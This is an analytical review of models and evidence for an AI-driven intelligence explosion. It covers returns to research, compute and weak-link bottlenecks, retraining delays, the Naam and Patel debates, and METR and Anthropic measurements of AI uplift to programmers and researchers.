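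Some of the human-only times depended on *r*. The AI Futures Project describes the estimate as crude. The modellers worked backwards from their own guess for the first gap. They used an *r* of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, both well above Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. These give *b* values of 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7 overall. Davidson and Houlden calculated that their model gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median.

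The AI Futures Model replaced this with a test based on research taste. The test assumes that AI does all the research and that the company gains nothing more from faster coding or extra computing power. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable and so speeds up software progress, which produces AI with even better taste. The AI Futures Project calls this loop a taste-only singularity if it is strong enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

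Three inputs determine the strength of the loop: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here *b* refers to doublings of AI's uplift to software progress. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* stays constant, the totals are:

| *b* | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
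|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (AI 2027 takeoff model) | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 (AI Futures Model, median case) | 45 months | 13 years |

In the median case, then, taste alone does not sustain an explosion. Put into the toy model's formula, a *b* of 1.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. But the uncertainty is large: in December 2025, 38% of the model's simulations had a *b* below 1, and 17% had one below 0.7. (The model also gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median, which is a different result.)

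Most of the change from AI 2027 comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste (its skill at choosing experiments) improves. The modellers based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This is better than working backwards from a guessed date, though taste may not improve at the same speed as those abilities.

The full model can still produce a fast takeoff when *b* is above 1, because the company's computing power keeps growing and automated coding still helps a little. Takeoffs also tend to be faster when the superhuman coder arrives early. Among simulations in which it arrives in 2027, 35% have a *b* lower than AI 2027's. The modellers built in part of this link by assuming that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo was unsure about the link, since a later takeoff would begin with far more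 computing power.

### Cheaper copies and smarter AI

If AI gets cheaper to run, a company can run more copies, but if one copy can't identify which experiments are worth doing, two copies probably can't either. A smarter AI might be able to identify them, but if it costs as much to run as the old one, the company has no more AI researchers than before.

The growth equation doesn't show this difference because it has only a single measure of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden convert better capabilities into an equivalent number of extra copies, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than research taste. Tadepalli objects that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

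Tadepalli's own model separates the two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both to be above 1:

- If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does more and more of the tasks it can already do, and the tasks that still need people hold back the rest.
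- If only capability improves fast enough, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An AI workforce equivalent to 1,000 researchers can add at most 1,000 researchers' worth of work, however many kinds of task it can do.

The lower of the two values sets the long-run pace. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly AI needs less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance, giving growth of about 2.5 times a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4 times a year. The ratio, using logarithmic growth rates, is:

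efficiency *r* = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously needed people. He then takes METR's growth rate for models since 2023 and attributes 46% of it to software. Combined with an assumption about how easily one research task can substitute for another, these figures give a capability *r* of 3.45.

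In simulations, efficiency passed the test 56% of the time and capability 85%, but both passed in only 49%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the lower value in 80% of simulations, which is a firmer result. The capability figure might be too high, though, if real research contains more long projects that need judgement than METR's tasks do, because a longer horizon would then automate less of that research.

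Better data on efficiency would help most in answering this question. The four estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% a year to more than tripling each year. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work at any scale of computing. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

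Ord calls growth from cheaper copies alone an efficiency explosion, and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli finds that efficiency alone isn't enough, but in that model some tasks always need a human, while the models Ord has in mind begin with AI that can already do research as well as people. Neither account describes the explosion that the AI Futures Project considers most likely, in which AI's research taste far exceeds any human's. In Tadepalli's model, that would count only as greater efficiency on tasks AI can already do.

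About 60% of Davidson and Houlden's distribution for *r*, 49% of Tadepalli's simulations and 38% of the AI Futures Project's meet their respective conditions for acceleration. These conditions differ, so the figures don't measure the same thing. The figures are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden rely on Epoch's estimates of *r*, as do Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth. The figures are similar mostly because the central estimates are close to the threshold, so modest changes in the inputs could turn an explosion into a slowdown, or the reverse.

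### How short can the loop get?

The growth equation also assumes that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a better AI before that AI can work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so ability can't become infinite, however large the improvements are. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, if each generation takes three months and squares ability, ability goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in a year, a more than thirty-thousandfold increase.

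In the earlier example with a *b* of 0.7 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling takes only a week. Either the company gets through a whole generation in that week, or each generation has to be much more than twice as good as the last. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero, because some steps, such as retraining, will always take time. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue for a while at a faster exponential rate, and then level off as AI approaches some limit.

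A minimum generation time affects the end of an explosion more than its beginning. Davidson and Houlden's model already has a ceiling that prevents infinite growth, so the minimum would mainly slow its fastest runs. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, though it is above 1 in exactly the same cases. He warns that measuring it over a limited period can't prove that an explosion will happen or rule one out, because the relationship between effort and progress may change later. A value above 1 is evidence for continued acceleration, but noisy measurements close to 1 are weak evidence either way. Faster progress at a company such as Anthropic doesn't show that *r* is above 1 if the company is also adding staff and computing power, since either could sustain growth that AI research alone could not.

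## Could scarce computing power or other bottlenecks hold progress back?

A company whose AI did all its research would still need computing power to run experiments. If it had ten times as many AI researchers but the same computing power for experiments, it would probably get less than ten times as much done. The size of the shortfall depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, for instance by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

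### Ten times the labour on the same computers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company minimising its costs will use about σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding only labour eventually stops helping.

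With equal weights on experiment compute *C* and labour *L*, the type of formula that the AI Futures Model uses becomes:

research effort = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ equals 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which here is the square root of *C* × *L*. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
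|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.87 (mild complements) | 2.9 | 6.7 | 13 | 88 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

The 0.87 matches the AI Futures Model's median ρ, although that model counts only coding as labour. At 0.87, the gain from more labour has a ceiling, but even a thousandfold increase in labour leaves the gain far below it. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase captures most of the possible gain.

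Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must be above 2. If σ is below 1, growth can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

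These conditions are for acceleration that never ends. Temporary acceleration only requires that *r* multiplied by labour's current share of the contribution exceed 1. That share shrinks as labour becomes plentiful. Suppose *r* is 3 and labour's share starts at one half. At a σ of 0.5, progress stops accelerating once AI labour has doubled. At 0.87, it keeps accelerating until AI labour has grown nearly ninetyfold. So a σ below 1 doesn't rule out a very large burst of progress. In a forum discussion of the paper, Whitfill added that σ might itself fall over time, in which case an explosion could start and then fizzle.

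### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power. Their main estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and employees strong substitutes.

They tried a second version that counts only the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. Their estimate of σ fell to about zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

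| Data or method | σ for raw computing power | σ for frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main negative estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu describe the variants as qualitatively similar. This somewhat overstates the similarity of the last row, where the estimate for raw computing power falls below the dividing line of 1.

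The two versions give different interpretations of the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like they were substituting it for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that frontier-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them.

The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true one stayed constant, but it could bias both if the true one changed. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of frontier-size experiments and puts the same training-compute figures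 on both sides of the regression. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, whereas they had assumed that training took three times as much as research.

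Evidence from other industries doesn't settle the value of σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch's researchers said they knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter", but noted that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. The formula treats both inputs alike, so someone who assumed strong complementarity, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, for a research team in 2012 would conclude that unlimited computing power could at most double its output. The history of deep learning since then makes that hard to believe. A single σ probably doesn't hold over such large changes, which is a problem for optimists too, because an explosion would involve changes just as large.

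### Weak links

People are another scarce input for as long as AI can't do every research task. The economist Charles Jones and his co-authors, including Philippe Aghion and Christopher Tonetti, model the economy as a set of complementary tasks. The tasks that machines can't do are weak links, which hold back output however cheap the other tasks become. Tadepalli applies almost the same mechanics to AI research. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks and is available in unlimited quantity, research can rise by at most:

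1 / (1 − *x*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which allows at most about 6 times as much research when AI does half the tasks, 370 times as much at 90% and more than 100,000 times as much at 99%. The limits on automation have the same form in the AI Futures Model, where σ is one third, and in Davidson's model, where it is two thirds.

The ceiling rises very steeply towards the end, so weak links can delay an explosion much more easily than they can prevent one. They stop mattering once AI can do everything, but a shortage of experiment compute would remain. Tadepalli's model leaves out both experiment compute and training compute. Accounting for a serious shortage of either would lower the share of simulations that produced an explosion, which was 49%.

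Weak links also affect how much a more capable AI adds to research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) analyses the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more research a gain in AI ability produces. In a field where researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, a cleverer researcher may add little.

### When the rest of the economy joins in

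Automation outside software could loosen these bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

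A made-up example with two sectors shows why the connections between sectors matter. Suppose that 1% better software raises the yearly amount of new software progress by 0.8% and of new hardware progress by 0.3%, while 1% better hardware raises new hardware progress by 0.8% and new software progress by 0.3%. Growth in either sector alone would slow down, because a 1% improvement in its technology raises its yearly progress by only 0.8%, less than the 1% needed to keep growth steady. But if both technologies improve by 1%, new progress in each sector rises by 1.1%, and growth speeds up. With more sectors, growth speeds up if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects is above 1.

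In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at 13% of tasks in every sector if automation spreads evenly. It also gives hardware research an outsized role because returns there have diminished much less than elsewhere.

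The 13% threshold seems compatible with the weak-link argument only if the automated share of tasks keeps rising. With σ at one third, automating 13% of tasks and stopping there would raise output by at most 23%, however good the machines became. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, which nobody can determine from a growth model. The economic part of the loop, which depends on new factories and data centres, could restart a stalled software explosion, but probably not within months.

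### Waiting for the next training run

Retraining is one of the steps that keep Ord's generation time from falling to zero. Because retraining can take months, Forethought treats it as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, alongside fixed experiment compute.

Better software allows shorter runs, but at a price. Suppose a company's last run took 100 days, and its software has since become ten times as efficient. On the same computers:

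| Length of the new run | Effective compute compared with the old model |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 times |
| 30 days | 3 times |
| 10 days | The same |

The company can have a much better model later or a slightly better one sooner. Some improvements, such as better tools, can help existing models straight away.

The original AI Futures Model applied software gains immediately. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training run explicitly, which made takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. In his own forecast, Halstead also allowed for steps that have to happen one after another, by giving a 25% chance that getting from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes at least six months, regardless of the model's equations. He also capped the length of many of the slow takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help with hardware.

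Extra researchers can't remove such steps. A post by Epoch AI on limits to parallel work criticises the standard growth equation for assuming that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Research has to be split into useful pieces that people or AIs can work on at the same time, and the results then have to be combined. The post still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion, so its objection is mainly to the timing.

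### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments would ease a shortage of computing power if their results carried over to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that they always do. Some of the largest efficiency gains, including those from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, depended on scale. Developers who kept increasing their computing power became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' gains were closer in size to ordinary hardware improvements.

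*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites yearly gains in training efficiency of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Over five years those compound to about 8 times and 98 times.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* already includes a reduction for the loss of easy gains at new scales. But scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An AI might test thousands of new designs on small models and discard the best one because its advantage was still tiny at that scale. If this happens often, Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth, and a fixed stock of computers could hold back even a very large AI workforce. An AI that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests would ease this limit. That skill is part of research taste, so the bottleneck partly depends on how good AI's research taste becomes.

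### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress, but argues that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sums up the supporting arguments: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability brings a smaller speed-up, faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power, and there is no sign yet of acceleration.

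Naam uses the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but the paper's own calculation leaves a much smaller gap. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software efficiency on AI ability

The paper puts the first at about 1, and the third is about 6.5 when ability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. The paper estimates from engineers' reported speed-ups that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. On these figures, the loop needs to be 1.7 times stronger, rather than 5 to 10 times.

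If the index rises by 15 points a year, 9% per point means that AI multiplies research productivity inside AI companies by 3.6 each year, compared with the eightfold increase needed. If Naam's gap refers to the same threshold, it implies only 1.5% to 3% per point, or 25% to 55% a year. The 9% figure is probably too high, because engineers are reporting on their own work and faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. But the paper also finds that the effect has been growing, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later.

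Naam's claim that there was no acceleration has fared worse. It conflicts with METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic driven largely by AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. The evidence is partly private and comes from one company. It also does not refute Naam's main argument, because AI can speed up research without the feedback loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

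### Patel's replies

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where well-defined problems can be solved with persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas. AI companies need methods that work and don't much care whether anyone understands why. His example is the transformer, which he says researchers could have invented two years earlier because most of the ideas were already available.

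In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to people who said AI was nowhere near this useful in their own jobs. He agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI only has to become very good at AI research, which would then improve its other abilities. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

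Another objector, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel answered with measures he thinks capture general ability, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 material could work out general relativity. He also pointed out that methods invented for one task often help with others. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

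Wu also doubted that AI could produce the necessary data. Patel cited a study he had funded by the Princeton student Jerry Han, who compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so an AI that could replace them could presumably do it too. This is good evidence against a data bottleneck in initial training, but it is less relevant to later training on specialised jobs, where the useful data may have to come from people who know the work.

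The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the computing power needed to check results. Checking a finished proof takes little, but checking a new training method means training a model, and a convincing check may need one close to the largest size. Patel's general-relativity test would need a new model for each attempt. AI research can therefore be easy to verify and still be short of computing power. Patel's claim that narrow progress spreads is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how AI's progress can accelerate in optimising algorithms but not in wider economic work, or run into a limit on the parts it improves. If AI removes almost all the resources needed for half of the training process and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole process still needs about half the resources it did before.

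### What would test these claims?

The cheapest proposal for measuring σ is a survey. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But under the formula, doubling labour multiplies progress by 1.46 if σ is 2, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.33 if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about a tenfold increase would work much better, because the multiples would be 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8. The paper also proposes randomised experiments that vary labour and computing power, using AI agents instead of people to save money. A company could give one team ten or a hundred times as many agents as another without hiring anyone, though the results would apply only to the kinds of work that agents can already do.

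To test how much scale matters, researchers could take a random sample of the ideas that small experiments rejected and try them on much larger models. If the small experiments had ranked the ideas correctly, Patel's optimism about automated search would look more justified. Companies could check the retraining delay in their own records by measuring how much of each year's improvement reached their AI researchers before the next full training run.

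The size of Naam's gap depends on how much more research a company gets from each new model. A trial could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model, give them equal compute for experiments, and measure completed research instead of lines of code. Repeating the trial with each release would show whether the gain per ECI point is closer to 2% or 9%, and whether it is rising towards 15%.

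## Which inputs are measured and which are guessed?

Forecasters can measure training compute, benchmark scores and revenue, and they know roughly how large the errors are. They estimate algorithmic progress and uplift from limited data. They rely mostly on judgement to set the threshold for an Automated Coder, the growth of AI's research taste and the returns to research, *r*.

| Input | Basis | Main weakness |
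|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Measured | Outsiders often have to infer it |
| Benchmark scores | Measured | Few tasks are hard enough for the newest models |
| Revenue | Measured | It depends on prices as well as on ability |
| Algorithmic progress | Thin data | Estimates run from 9% a year to more than a tripling |
| Present uplift | Thin data | Estimates for coding run from about 1 to 4 |
| Threshold for an Automated Coder | Judged | Nobody has observed one |
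| Growth of research taste | Judged | Tests are new and cover only part of the skill |
| Returns to research, *r* | Judged | A measured starting value, then several large guessed adjustments |

Even the measured inputs need care. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, according to figures from the *Financial Times* and others that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected on his blog. That pace would multiply revenue by seven in a year, the top of the range that the AI Futures Project assumes, but it is based on only two months of growth, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability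 "increasingly fraught".

### How far the judgements move the result

The threshold for an Automated Coder is vague, but its exact value has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In the earlier extrapolations, tripling the required time horizon or raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delayed the date by six months or less. The revenue threshold matters more, since a tenfold change moves the date by over a year.

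A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised a more basic objection to the uplift threshold, which is that even a large speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI could do anything without them. The full model partly addresses this by estimating the point at which AI can do every coding task, but the estimate still depends on how much AI speeds up the people who use it.

Judgements about research taste have a much larger effect, but on takeoff rather than the coding date. The strength of the feedback loop from taste is proportional to the slope (how quickly AI's taste improves) times the logarithm of the multiplier (the best researcher's advantage over the median one). In August 2026 Lifland raised both the slope and the multiplier after seeing results from a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. The results also influenced Halstead's values. Kokotajlo's slope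 was already higher than Lifland's or Halstead's.

The table shows roughly what these choices imply if Lifland's earlier values produced the December 2025 median case, in which the doubling ratio *b* was 1.2. All other inputs are unchanged. As before, the first doubling of AI's uplift to software progress takes six months.

| Forecaster | Slope | Multiplier | *b* | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
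| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 13 years |
| Lifland, from August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.06 | 7 years |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 | 3 years |

Three colleagues who had seen the same evidence therefore disagreed about whether progress would slow down or accelerate.

The returns to research, *r*, have a similar effect. Suppose AI does all the research, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. With an *r* of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, progress becomes ten times as fast after about three years. With an *r* of 3.6, the top of their range, it takes ten months, and with an *r* below 1 it never happens. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a lower estimate of the compute needed for AGI brought full automation nine years closer.

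Better data on taste and *r* would therefore narrow forecasts of takeoff the most. For the coding date, present uplift is the bigger problem, since it had the largest effect in the simple uplift extrapolation. Researchers can also test present uplift today, unlike *r* under full automation.

### Trials of programmers with and without AI

METR has run two randomised trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

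METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who had a median of ten years' experience. The table converts changes in task time into uplift by dividing the time without AI by the time with it.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
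| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Kokotajlo took his low-end evidence, "1.04 to 1.2", from the last two rows. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect, and METR thinks both estimates are too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

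METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Timing had become unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

A reanalysis gives some idea of what the missing tasks might have added. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any developer was 25%. Developers may have held back the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true average could be well above 6%. Still, a 12% gain on the promising tasks they did submit is far below the fourfold gains that some AI company staff report.

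### Why staff report so much more

In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives their median answer as about four times the output they would have had without any AI. The polls covered different groups, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, since heavy users should have reported more uplift than the average employee. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4.

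People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The AI Futures Project argues that a steady bias would affect the level of uplift more than its growth, which is true if people inflate the gain by the same proportion each time. But the calculated growth rate also depends on the first estimate of the gain, which was small. If Anthropic's staff had misjudged their speed in September 2025 as badly as METR's developers had that spring, their true uplift would have been below 1, and "uplift minus 1" would have been negative, with no doubling time. Anthropic's staff knew the tools better, so their error was probably smaller, but even a modest error would change the calculated rate considerably.

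Respondents may also be counting tasks they would not have done without AI. Suppose AI lets a researcher build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. The speed-up is large, but the researcher would never have spent two days on the dashboard, because it isn't worth that much. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording. Anthropic's poll asked about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded the dashboard, but METR suspects that people answering such polls still include tasks like it.

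Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiasts.

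The same respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and estimated 2 times for a year later. On these figures, uplift minus 1 doubles about every seven months, compared with the 3.5 months that the AI Futures Project derived from Anthropic's polls. Recollections are weak evidence, but at least the same people answered the same question about both dates.

Transcripts of people working with coding agents remove the need to rely on memory, but they don't show how valuable the work was. METR (2026) used transcripts from January 2026 to estimate that Claude Code cut the time seven of its technical staff needed for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their uplift, because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do best.

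Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could mean 1% or 49%. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people chose a higher answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said that it didn't.

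METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups strongly pressured anyone. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the company, and concluded that the survey itself provided little evidence. Staff seem to overstate how much AI helps them, but this survey's wording and follow-ups probably biased their answers downward, so forecasters can't correct every self-report by lowering it.

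### Eight times the code

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, though some of his colleagues disagree with his argument.

Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code can't mean eight times the research. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI and that AI has not helped with the other half. In the simplest model, with *M* for the increase in code and β for the original share of time spent on it:

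researcher uplift = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that code and other work are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements. Surprisingly, the answer barely changes if they are. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two:

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed to produce 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
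| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding once it gets faster, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times the code. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel here because the eightfold increase is close to 7.4 (the square of the number *e*). The table also suggests that Anthropic could find σ by recording how much time its researchers now spend coding.

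The calculation treats every line of code as equally useful. Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, lowers researcher uplift to about 2.

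Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times its old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that old level within two quarters. This is a good argument against wordiness, but a weaker one against an increase in barely useful code, which people might produce more of as code gets easier to write. If AI's code were 1.5 times as long as it needed to be and half of it were worthless, useful output would have risen by a factor of 2.7 and research by a factor of only 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he points out that any help from AI with the rest of the job would raise that figure.

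Faster researchers speed up the company's progress by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt in which overall progress rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55:

| Researcher uplift | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 |

In April 2026 Anthropic put the effect of AI on its overall progress at "well short of" a doubling. If that estimate and Greenblatt's rule are both roughly right, the staff poll's fourfold gain can't apply to research work as a whole, while Kwa's estimate is barely consistent with them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still put the speed-up below twofold in its August risk report. Kokotajlo's median of 2 for coding uplift looks low next to these figures, since AI should help more with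 coding than with research in general.

### Testing research taste

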